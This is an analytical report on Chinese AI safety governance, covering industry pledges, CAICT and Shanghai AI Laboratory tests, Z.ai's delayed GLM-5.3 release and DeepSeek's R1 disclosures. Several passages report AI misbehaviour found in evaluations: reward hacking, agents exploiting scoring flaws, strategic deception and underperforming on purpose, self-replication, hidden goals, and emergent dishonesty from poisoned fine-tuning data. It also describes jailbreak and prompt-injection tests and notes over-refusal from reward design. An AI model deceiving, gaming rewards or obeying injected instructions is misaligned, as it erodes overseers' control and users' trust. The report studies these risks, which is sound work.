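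It is unclear whether DeepSeek signed the new version. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from the second round. Concordia AI found that the pledge's website had added five names to the original seventeen: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. Both accounts could be correct if the website simply kept the 2024 signatories, including DeepSeek, on its list. A reader's comment below the article suggests instead that the "second round" was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had to sign. The comment is weak evidence, but CnAISDA's published text has no list of signatories to settle the question.

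Not much depends on the answer. DeepSeek signed the original pledge, and the parts of it that concern testing and disclosure did not change.

There is little evidence of how well companies comply with the pledge. CAICT began collecting examples of how they carry it out in March 2025, and the website summarises 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found these too generic to show what any particular company does. CAICT has promised more disclosure and testing, which is more than the White House arranged for the voluntary commitments it obtained from American companies in 2023. CnAISDA is not equipped to enforce the pledge. According to Elmgren and colleagues, it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own as of October 2025.

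The alliance has also collected a separate set of commitments on agent safety, which thirteen Chinese companies signed in early February 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

### Convergence, or the same words for different things

Singer reads the 2024 pledge as evidence that Chinese and Western developers agree on the need for safeguards. Its wording overlaps with the Seoul text, and is identical in places, so he infers that the Seoul text directly inspired it. He also sees a familiar pattern in Chinese policy, in which the government launches a domestic version of an idea before it accepts the international one. In 2023, China announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit. If the pledge fits that pattern, it was a step towards accepting the Seoul text.

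Events have supported him only in part. Two of the sixteen companies that could have signed the Seoul commitments, MiniMax and 01.AI, did so within about ten days of his article. By October 2025, Singer and his co-authors Elmgren and Guest had concluded that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had done what they promised. The three also called compliance elsewhere patchy.

Colville, writing for the China Media Project in the summer of 2025, accepts that the wording is similar but thinks the signatories mean something different by it. His main premise is that Chinese companies understand *anquan* as the internet regulator defines it, with political security first. The regulator's standard for testing chatbots had been in preparation since at least February 2024, and ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to it, so the companies knew to expect it when they signed the pledge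 in December.

Colville also tested the products. Zhipu sends people to international meetings on AI safety, but when he asked its model about Taiwan's democratisation, the answer was that there was no such process. He sees the pledge as a Party-led initiative that relies on companies as partners.

His evidence shows that the companies censor their models, which the filing rules already require, but it doesn't show that they understood this pledge as a promise to censor. The pledge came from the industry ministry's alliance rather than the internet regulator, and its six commitments do not mention socialist values or national unity. A company that censors its model can also do other kinds of testing, such as checking whether the model can design a pathogen.

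Singer's evidence is also indirect. A company can easily copy phrases from a respected international document, and doing so may simply make it look better abroad.

Singer and Colville disagree about what signatories test for when they red-team a model and what they do with the results. Singer would have a strong case if companies published tests for weapons and cyberattacks, set a level of danger in advance, and held back a model that reached it. Colville would have a strong case if the companies' internal question banks turned out to have many questions about Taiwan and Xinjiang but none about pathogens. The 43 summaries don't help answer either question. CAICT's tests are more useful because CAICT helped create the pledge and then had to decide what a safety test should contain.

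### How CAICT tests models

CAICT and the industry alliance launched their AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024, eight months before the pledge. It covered mostly conventional topics in ethics, data security and content, but it also included questions about hazardous chemicals and tested whether a model showed hostility to humanity or a tendency to seek power.

The published results then became narrower, and the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, where a model presents false statements as fact. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that all fifteen models in CAICT's tests had hallucination rates above 10%. These rates are useful to people considering a chatbot for legal advice, but they have little to do with severe risks.

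CAICT's assessment of coding models in July 2025 was closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation. It covered fifteen open models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. All three companies had signed the pledge. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

CAICT published the detailed results that November. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to trick them, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. Anyone could already download these models, so poor results could embarrass the developer but not prevent the release.

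CAICT withheld the names from most of its results, which also spares the companies much of the embarrassment. Still, at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated medium or high risk, because eleven of the fifteen models received those ratings and only six came from Zhipu and DeepSeek. The ratings alone don't show who made the two high-risk models.

DeepSeek's R1 is one of the exceptions to the anonymity. According to ChinAI, CAICT and Ant Group found in a joint test that 6% of R1's reasoning processes involved "sensitive categories". CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. CAICT also described an unnamed Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output tripled when testers tried to induce it to misbehave.

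Singer could point to the coding tests, which measure help with cyberattacks and have no equivalent in the filing standard. But the same CAICT report partly supports Colville. It finds that foreign benchmarks emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. The report also gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority, on the grounds that the harm would be very severe but is unlikely soon, and recommends long-term monitoring. Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, given Yu's warning four months earlier.

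CAICT's priorities changed again in February 2026, when it released version 2.0 of the benchmark. The new version covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, and adds tests for agents and for settings such as energy, finance and transport. Its stated scope is much closer to what American and British testers look for, which weakens any claim that official Chinese testing covers only content.

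The first results of 2026 concerned agents that run on users' own devices. AI Safety in China reports that these agents rarely produced harmful content, but that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT then invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish the results. The tests covered only part of the new benchmark, in categories that included coding models, smartphones, development platforms and the use of agents in security work. When CAICT announced the tests, it had not said when it would test for the full range of new risks, including deception and loss of control.

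## Shanghai AI Laboratory: a published risk framework and its tests

CAICT's ratings measured how risky a model was but didn't include guidance for its developer. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the state-backed institute that builds the Intern models, has tried to provide that guidance in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI and published in July 2025. The framework identifies severe risks, sets thresholds that a model should not cross, and describes what a developer should do at each one. It is the closest Chinese counterpart to the safety frameworks of OpenAI or Anthropic, though those companies wrote rules for themselves and the Shanghai framework is advice for developers in general.

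Elmgren and colleagues note that the framework's release coincided with the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA launched its revised pledge at the same event, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists the laboratory among CnAISDA's founding members. The laboratory's framework defines frontier risks, which the pledge left undefined.

The laboratory also tested other developers' models against its lines and reported the results that month in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Version 2.0 of the framework followed in July 2026. Four months later, Concordia AI and Z.ai published Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a companion for models that anyone can download.

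### Lines and zones

Version 2.0 takes a developer through six stages:

1. identify how a model could cause severe harm, through misuse, accidents, loss of control or effects on society as a whole;
2. set thresholds for each risk;
3. analyse the model against them before development, before deployment and afterwards;
4. evaluate the results and assign the model to a zone;
5. mitigate the risk until it is acceptable;
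6. govern the whole process through risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility.

The framework centers on two kinds of threshold, red lines and yellow lines. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, which the first version ties to a concrete threat scenario that could lead to that outcome. Each scenario combines a deployment environment (where the model is deployed), a threat source (who or what could cause the harm) and an enabling capability (the model's ability that makes the harm possible).

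The two lines create three zones. The 2026 companion changes what each zone requires when a developer wants to publish the weights.

| Zone | Models in general, 2025 | Open-weight models, 2026 companion |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Stronger protections and controlled deployment | Staged release, or access only for vetted users or through an API |
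| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk falls | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

Under the "or both" wording, a developer that crosses a red line could keep the model off the market and continue training it.

The zones are based on what the laboratory calls the "AI-45° Law", which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024. The name refers to a graph of safety against capability, where the line rises at 45 degrees if both improve at the same rate. This is an aspiration rather than a law, and it would be hard to check because safety and capability have no common unit. The 2025 tests suggest that developers were not achieving it, since safety scores for cyber offence, manipulation and collusion gradually worsened in newer models.

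### One risk, from scenario to action

Suppose a company trains a model that is good at finding the mistake in a failed biology experiment. The worry is that someone with some laboratory training who keeps failing to grow a dangerous pathogen, and has no expert to ask, could use the model for help. That person is the threat source, and troubleshooting is the enabling capability. The deployment environment might be a public chatbot, a tool for vetted scientists or a downloadable file.

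To test this, the Shanghai testers measure how well a model spots errors in laboratory protocols. They also test its knowledge of hazardous biology and its tendency to refuse questions on the subject. If the results make the scenario plausible, the model has crossed the yellow line. According to Tse and colleagues, the general framework then relies on verifying users' identities, restricting API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy the model. If the model could help bring about the unacceptable outcome and the company cannot reduce the risk, the company should suspend the model.

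None of those yellow-zone measures works once the company has published the weights. Under the companion, the company should therefore judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after further training, and treat it as crossing the line at a lower level of capability. A skilled team can remove the refusals once and upload the result for everyone else, most of whom could not retrain a large model themselves.

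The companion also adds a fourth element, societal resilience. If companies that synthesise DNA must check every order for dangerous sequences, society can tolerate a more capable model, so a model could be acceptable in one country but not in another. This works for a service that a company can switch on country by country, but it is much harder to apply to a model released as a downloadable file, which reaches well-prepared and unprepared countries on the same day.

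### The first tests

The 2025 tests covered eighteen models: eight from Alibaba and DeepSeek, nine from American companies, and one from Mistral. All were available before testing ended on 10 July 2025, and none was the laboratory's own. For some tasks the testers used Inspect, software developed by the UK AI Security Institute, which should make those tests easier for foreign researchers to repeat.

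No model crossed a red line. Results below that level varied a lot by area.

| Risk area | What the testers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles, and attacks from first analysis to working exploit | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Protocol troubleshooting, hazardous knowledge, refusals | Testers could not rule out yellow for most models |
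| Persuasion and manipulation | How far a model shifts the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, and underperforming on purpose | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Whether a model hides a goal that differs from its developer's | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
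| Collusion | Groups of agents committing fraud | No zone assigned |

The test for uncontrolled AI research measured whether the model secretly pursued a different goal. It did not measure whether a model can carry out AI research without human help, which is how it might speed up its own improvement. The result is useful but less reassuring than it looks, because a model could pass and still be an excellent researcher.

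The choice of models also makes the results less reassuring. From OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the testers mostly picked cheaper models, such as o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already available. Others on the list were so weak that they were never likely to cross a line for risks such as autonomous cyberattacks. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks that require several steps and tools, o4-mini scored 61.2 and DeepSeek's R1 50.3, while the smallest Llama model scored 4.9.

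Most models landed in the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for controlled deployment under the framework. Yet all eighteen were already available, and anyone could download thirteen of them. If the laboratory meant the yellow line as a threshold for action, several of those thirteen probably should not have been openly released. Otherwise, the line only marks a concern. The test report urges collective action on the risks in general, which doesn't settle which meaning the laboratory intended.

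### Newer models

The laboratory tested a new set of thirteen models for version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), eight from six Chinese companies and five from American companies. This set was stronger than the previous one and included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The text still names DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral among the model families studied, but the list of models includes none of them, so this version provides no new evidence about DeepSeek.

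For cyber offence, the team expanded its PACEbench test to 32 environments. In a separate set of hacking puzzles, models quickly solved the easy and moderately hard ones but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at changing their approach after an error. This finding was soon outdated. Testing ended on 31 January 2026, and by May Google's Gemini had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test.

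Newer reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than older ones. The team also trained models to resist manipulation by other models. This reduced the resulting shifts in opinion by up to 62.36% without harming general ability, but it doesn't protect people from persuasive models.

In the work on deception, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too when flawed examples made up as little as 1–5% of the data used for further training. Companies routinely train open-weight models on their own data and could include that proportion of flawed examples without noticing.

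To study the risk of uncontrolled AI research, the team tested agents that change as they work by storing memories and building tools for later use. Some learned to exploit flaws in the test's scoring or reused unsafe tools. Written safety reminders gave only superficial protection. The team also observed agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It cautiously concluded that taking part in the network may not make agents less safe.

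Version 1.5, published seven months later, updated five of the seven risk areas but omitted collusion as well as biological and chemical risks. Leaving out biological and chemical risks is more surprising, because the first version could not rule out the yellow zone for them and called for detailed threat modelling and deeper testing. The update therefore does not show whether newer models had entered that zone. Its summary table also no longer lists the zone for each risk.

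### Beside Google DeepMind's thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has an early warning level and a more serious one, similar to the yellow and red lines. Its "alert thresholds" are test results which suggest that a model may be approaching a "critical capability level". This wording is from version 2.0, which Google replaced in September 2025.

Both frameworks rely on judgment as well as test scores. Google can attach an alert to a test score, but it describes the dangerous capability in words and has to judge whether a model has reached it. The Shanghai testers also have scores, but Tse and colleagues recommend setting thresholds for open-weight models through "a holistic judgment" of capability, attackers, deployment and society's defences. Two careful companies could apply that method to the same model and reach different answers. American frameworks generally do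 badly on this point when judged against the 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which come partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance.

Google decides whether its own models have crossed a risk threshold, and the Shanghai framework also leaves that decision to the developer's internal committees. The laboratory's published assessments come from outside the companies that built the models, which is an advantage over self-assessment, but those companies have no obligation to act on them.

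The frameworks differ more in what they promise once a model crosses a threshold. The Shanghai framework requires that a red-zone model be suspended in some form. Google DeepMind's framework emphasizes mitigations: protecting the weights from theft, training the model to behave safely, and detecting and responding to misuse. For a model that might deceive its operators, it says only that automated monitoring "may be applied". It also included conditions for halting development, but reviewers think Google has since weakened them.

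The Shanghai wording is firmer, but without that weakening, Google's promise would still be the stronger commitment because it names a company that has to keep it.

### Open weights and laboratories that trail the leaders

Nobody can recall published weights, so the companion recommends doing most of the safety work before release. It recommends that developers retrain a copy of the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, since ordinary tests show only the minimum the model can do. By that standard, a green result for a downloadable model means little unless the testers also tried to remove its safeguards.

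Those safeguards rarely last. Training on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone advanced methods for making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues think that filtering hazardous material out of the training data holds up better, because a user cannot reactivate something the model never learned. Filtering does not stop a user from giving the model a dangerous document and asking for help with it.

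The companion sets lighter requirements for models that trail the best closed ones, on the reasoning that a model adds little risk if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. A release that exceeds the closed frontier calls for the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below it needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance. But Webster put Chinese laboratories about six months behind American ones, so a Chinese developer could keep qualifying for lighter checks as its models became more dangerous in absolute terms. The companion covers part of this problem with a warning that small increases in risk can add up across releases and a request that developers review their thresholds periodically.

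The companion's treatment of loss of control is harder to defend. It adopts the general framework's red lines for that risk but omits the risk from its own analysis, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Yet a developer that discovers deceptive behaviour in a hosted model can withdraw the model, while users of a downloaded one may never install the correction, a point the companion itself makes about ordinary flaws.

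### A developer that tests its rivals

The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models and also grades other developers' models. This helps because people who train large models know how to get the most out of them in a test, but it also gives the laboratory an interest in how its rivals' models perform. The published ratings show no obvious favouritism. However, the laboratory's own Intern models appear in neither list, so the tests don't show how they would fare under its rules.

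Both rounds tested models that were already available. The laboratory has no known power to demand access to models before release or to see a company's internal test results. Neither does Concordia AI, which also runs a platform that monitors risks across models. As with CAICT's coding tests, the findings can influence the next model but come too late to stop the release of the model tested.

No leading Chinese company is known to have adopted the framework. Four months after the framework's release, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) still listed no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A Tsinghua University web page describes the test report, which it credits to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), as "Adopted by international AI safety institutions", but doesn't name any. Companies may use parts of the framework internally, but they haven't said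 so publicly.

Z.ai has come closest. Three of its staff helped write the companion, which cites the staged release of the company's GLM-5.3 model as an example of good practice. Co-writing recommendations shows more engagement than signing a general pledge, but it does not commit Z.ai to follow them. The companion contains no promise by the company to hold back a future model that reaches the red zone.

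## Z.ai: a signatory without a published framework delays a release

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and so promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It still had not published one in the summer of 2026. But that August it held back the weights of a new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks, citing the model's hacking ability.

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. By July its market value had risen from $7 billion to about $65 billion, though its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. These figures come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. Investors are valuing Z.ai on models it has yet to build, which gives the company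 a strong reason to release new ones quickly.

### What Z.ai told the surveys

Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's safety surveys in both 2025 and 2026. All the answers below are self-reported.

| Subject | 2025 answer | 2026 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, with implementation in progress | None published |
| Technical safety team | Confidential | A "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff |
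| Emergency response | Four of the five measures listed | All five |
| Model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk | Written policy requires telling the regulator | Same |
| Plan for keeping human-level AI under control | Exists, unpublished | Exists, unpublished |

The answers about the framework contradict each other. In a November 2025 tally, the Future of Life Institute repeated the claim that Z.ai had published a framework, but another part of the same edition listed none for the company. Z.ai could have published a document and withdrawn it, but nobody has pointed to one. The 2025 answer was most likely wrong, perhaps because whoever filled in the form was thinking of an internal policy. This likely error is a reason to be careful with the rest of the table.

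No framework from Z.ai is known to have appeared since the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

Z.ai reported that in an emergency it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and could quickly tighten safeguards or switch off particular abilities. It also reported a written response plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, and a protocol for contacting government agencies within 24 hours. It added a live drill in 2026. These measures cover only models on Z.ai's own servers, but the company publishes the weights of most of its models.

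Z.ai's policy on notifying the regulator looks stronger than OpenAI's, since OpenAI reported no written requirement to notify anyone. But Z.ai's policy takes effect only when a model crosses a limit that the company hasn't published.

In its survey, the Future of Life Institute also asked whether the company had trained a copy of its model to be good at dangerous tasks, as an attacker might, and then tested it. Such testing matters especially for open-weight models. In 2025 Z.ai answered that it had done this for biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and political content. Its 2026 answer appears to list only deception and autonomy. Z.ai gave no explanation, and it is hard to see why a company that publishes its weights would drop the five earlier areas.

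Z.ai also said in 2026 that it had not commissioned any outside organisation to test its flagship model for dangerous capabilities before release. The other four companies that replied, all American or American-owned, said they had. Reviewers credited Z.ai with some measures against threats involving models used inside the company, but gave few details and probably relied on the company's word.

Z.ai's only answer on whistleblowing was "No changes since last year", which let it skip the remaining questions on the subject. The reviewers urged the company to establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy.

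### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment on 8 July. CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with similar overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI's report also gave results on the model's cyber capabilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, on which Z.ai had published none.

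CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers without adding filters. For the safety tests, it used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services with the companies' filters switched on. The comparison is realistic for people who run GLM-5.2 on their own machines, since they also get it without filters, but Z.ai's own service may block more than these results suggest.

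CAISI first sent the model 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI got very different results when it asked for the work itself. The model never refused in 10 tasks that gave it up to 300 turns to develop an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a security flaw. The tasks included no stated criminal purpose, and security researchers do the same work legitimately. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after the guardrails on American models had blocked its requests. The same permissiveness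 therefore helps both attackers and defenders, and the model cannot distinguish between them.

GLM-5.2 complied with requests to develop exploits more readily than it could fulfil them. On the full exploit benchmark, which uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, it earned 21.4% of the available points. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 earned 38.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%. CAISI tested both with their filters switched off to measure their capabilities.

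In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The results therefore show weak refusals in biology, but they don't measure how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

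The model did better on hijacking, which is prompt injection aimed at agents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used software that searches for attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence than the first because it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

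CAISI belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival, which is a reason to read its reports carefully. But it praised GLM-5.2 where the results were good, and it described its method in enough detail for others to check much of it. It tested the model without removing its trained refusals, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### A faster rise in hacking ability

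Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company made it by giving the base model behind GLM-5.2 more post-training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

| Benchmark in Z.ai's tests | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
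| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits for known flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 293 |

CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, close to Z.ai's own figure of 24.4% despite the different set-ups. This makes Z.ai's other scores somewhat more credible. If those scores are right, GLM-5.3 matched the best American models at finding flaws but was still well behind them at turning flaws into attacks.

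Accounts differ on how much of this was accidental. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes cyber skills that emerged as Z.ai trained the model on longer and more varied software work. Axios reports that the company deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws and that its ability to exploit them grew much more than the company had intended, which reconciles the other two accounts.

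### What happened in the two weeks

Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 but let subscribers to its coding products use the model from the first day. It reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for selected partners and verified users. Z.ai acknowledged on X that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or used the model.

Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, 14 days after the announcement. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, quotes the company as saying it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities.

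It is much harder to find out what that evaluation consisted of. The *GLM-5.3* model card describes the capability benchmarks in detail, including the time limits and the websites the model could reach, but it contains no safety test results, pass mark, names of outside testers or description of what Z.ai changed. DeepLearning.AI's article mentions evaluation with "vetted security partners" but doesn't identify them either.

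Z.ai did describe one large exercise with Chinese security teams. MyBigPlunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that they used Z.ai's systems to search real open-source software and, after expert review, counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. By the announcement, Z.ai had publicly disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the projects. The exercise shows that the technology is useful to defenders, but it did not test whether the model would help a criminal. It may even be a reason for a longer delay, because anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 two weeks later could search the same projects, some of which had probably not yet fixed their flaws.

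Z.ai also promised "hardening". eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company added safeguards to reject malicious requests while still supporting legitimate defensive testing. Z.ai has not published refusal rates from before and after the hardening. The headline cyber scores in the model card match those Z.ai announced on 14 August. Either the hardening had no measurable effect on the model's performance in those tests, or Z.ai did not repeat them on the version it released. An outside laboratory could help show whether the hardening worked by giving GLM-5.3 the exploit tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused.

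The clearest documented change is in the licence. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. Under the new licence, a company with annual revenue above $10 billion needs a security review before it can offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. Z.ai carries out the review itself, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). The rule might lead a large cloud provider to add better filters, but criminals would ignore it, and it does not affect smaller hosting companies or people who run the model themselves.

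Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence while the full model's weights were still unavailable. The smaller model may be much less capable at hacking, in which case there was little reason to delay its release. But Z.ai's safety explanation covered only the full model, and it is unclear what tests Flash went through.

### Could the evaluation have stopped the release?

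Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge the August delay was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying a release of weights on safety grounds. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) lists GLM-5.1 among several Chinese models whose developers had also held back the weights that April, but those developers said the models needed more refinement.

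There are good grounds for taking that reason seriously. Z.ai measured a sharp increase in a dangerous ability, said so publicly, and changed its release plan in response, despite a competitive market and impatient customers. The launch of its API, the service through which businesses connect to the model, also slipped past its planned date of 18 August. KrASIA's *Inside Z.ai’s turnaround after falling behind in enterprise AI* describes a customer shouting over the phone that each day of delay was costing tens of thousands. Two weeks is also not an absurdly short time for testing. In the 2026 survey, two of the four other companies said the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester was more than two weeks but no more than three.

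Before it had the results of the evaluation, Z.ai announced when it would release the weights. SemiAnalysis (2026) quotes the launch post as promising that they would be public "soon in two weeks". Z.ai did not name a result that would lead it to wait longer, restrict access permanently or keep the weights private. It could still have postponed the release if the testers had found something alarming, and it may have had an undisclosed internal limit. But an outsider cannot tell whether the model could have failed the evaluation.

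The delay also suited Z.ai commercially. Saying that a model is too good at hacking to release immediately advertises the model, and Z.ai presented the launch as a help to defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". The safety concern could still be sincere, but the publicity offset some of the commercial loss from waiting two weeks.

Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, a competitor that sells closed models, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI's article suggests the alarm may be exaggerated because American and British government testers found that another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on ExploitBench. In Z.ai's tests, however, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the benchmark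 and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, so the government result is only mildly reassuring about GLM-5.3.

The most plausible account is that Z.ai had already decided to publish the weights and a risk finding led it to delay them. Under the Seoul commitments, a signatory should set its limit in advance and be prepared not to deploy a model that exceeds it. Z.ai could delay the release without doing either. American companies also paused work in 2026 without pointing to a published threshold, so Z.ai is not unusual in improvising. But a company can extend a pause in training when it learns something new, whereas Z.ai cannot withdraw GLM-5.3, whose model card has shown more than 410,000 downloads in a single month.

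## DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba: company disclosures and outside tests

DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published safety frameworks, and Moonshot AI did not join the 2024 Chinese pledge. The three companies instead describe their safety work in technical papers, software releases and launch announcements. Outsiders can compare those descriptions with how the models behave in tests.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

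In September 2025, *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek's paper on a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. In the paper's ethics statement, DeepSeek wrote that attackers can jailbreak R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. It also wrote that further training can undo the protections of any public model.

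A supplement to the paper gives results on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in several languages and under jailbreak attacks. DeepSeek concluded that R1's safety was "moderate" on its own, comparable with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that adding the company's "risk control system" raised it to a superior standard. People who download R1 don't get that added protection, because the weights don't include the system. The paper came out eight months after DeepSeek released the weights in January 2025.

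These tests measure how safely R1 answers. The ethics statement does not estimate how much R1 would help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

DeepSeek explains its safety training in more detail. It assembled 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under its own guidelines, and used them to train a reward model, a second model that scores R1's answers during training. The safety score covers the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness score covers only the final summary. Scoring the reasoning for safety makes sense because a model can give dangerous information there and then refuse in its final answer. The training didn't entirely remove the problem, judging by CAICT and Ant Group's joint test of R1's reasoning, though the "sensitive categories" they found there may be as much political as dangerous.

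DeepSeek scored R1's answer to each general prompt for either safety or helpfulness, not both. A needlessly cautious answer to a harmless question in the safety set would therefore not have lowered R1's score, which could train a model to refuse too often.

The paper also describes how DeepSeek tried to limit reward hacking. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek used fixed rules, with software checking whether an answer was right or a program passed its test cases. It avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. No such rule exists for judging an essay, so DeepSeek used learned reward models for general tasks but limited R1's exposure to them. The final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards from these models only in the last 400. It reports that more steps with those rewards may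 lead to reward hacking, and it calls the wider problem an open challenge.

Other developers can use that finding, but it concerns the training run, and DeepSeek responded by stopping before the model had learned to cheat the scorer. Benchmarks such as Gray Swan's are meant to test a separate question, whether a finished model exploits loopholes in its users' tasks.

DeepSeek's technical report on a later and much larger model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has no section on safety. Its table of contents runs from the model's architecture to Chinese writing and white-collar tasks. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using reward models suited to each field, and then combined them into one model. If some of those reward models are learned, the weakness DeepSeek described in R1's training could reappear in each specialist.

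### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The same month that *Nature* published the R1 paper, CAISI released an evaluation of R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

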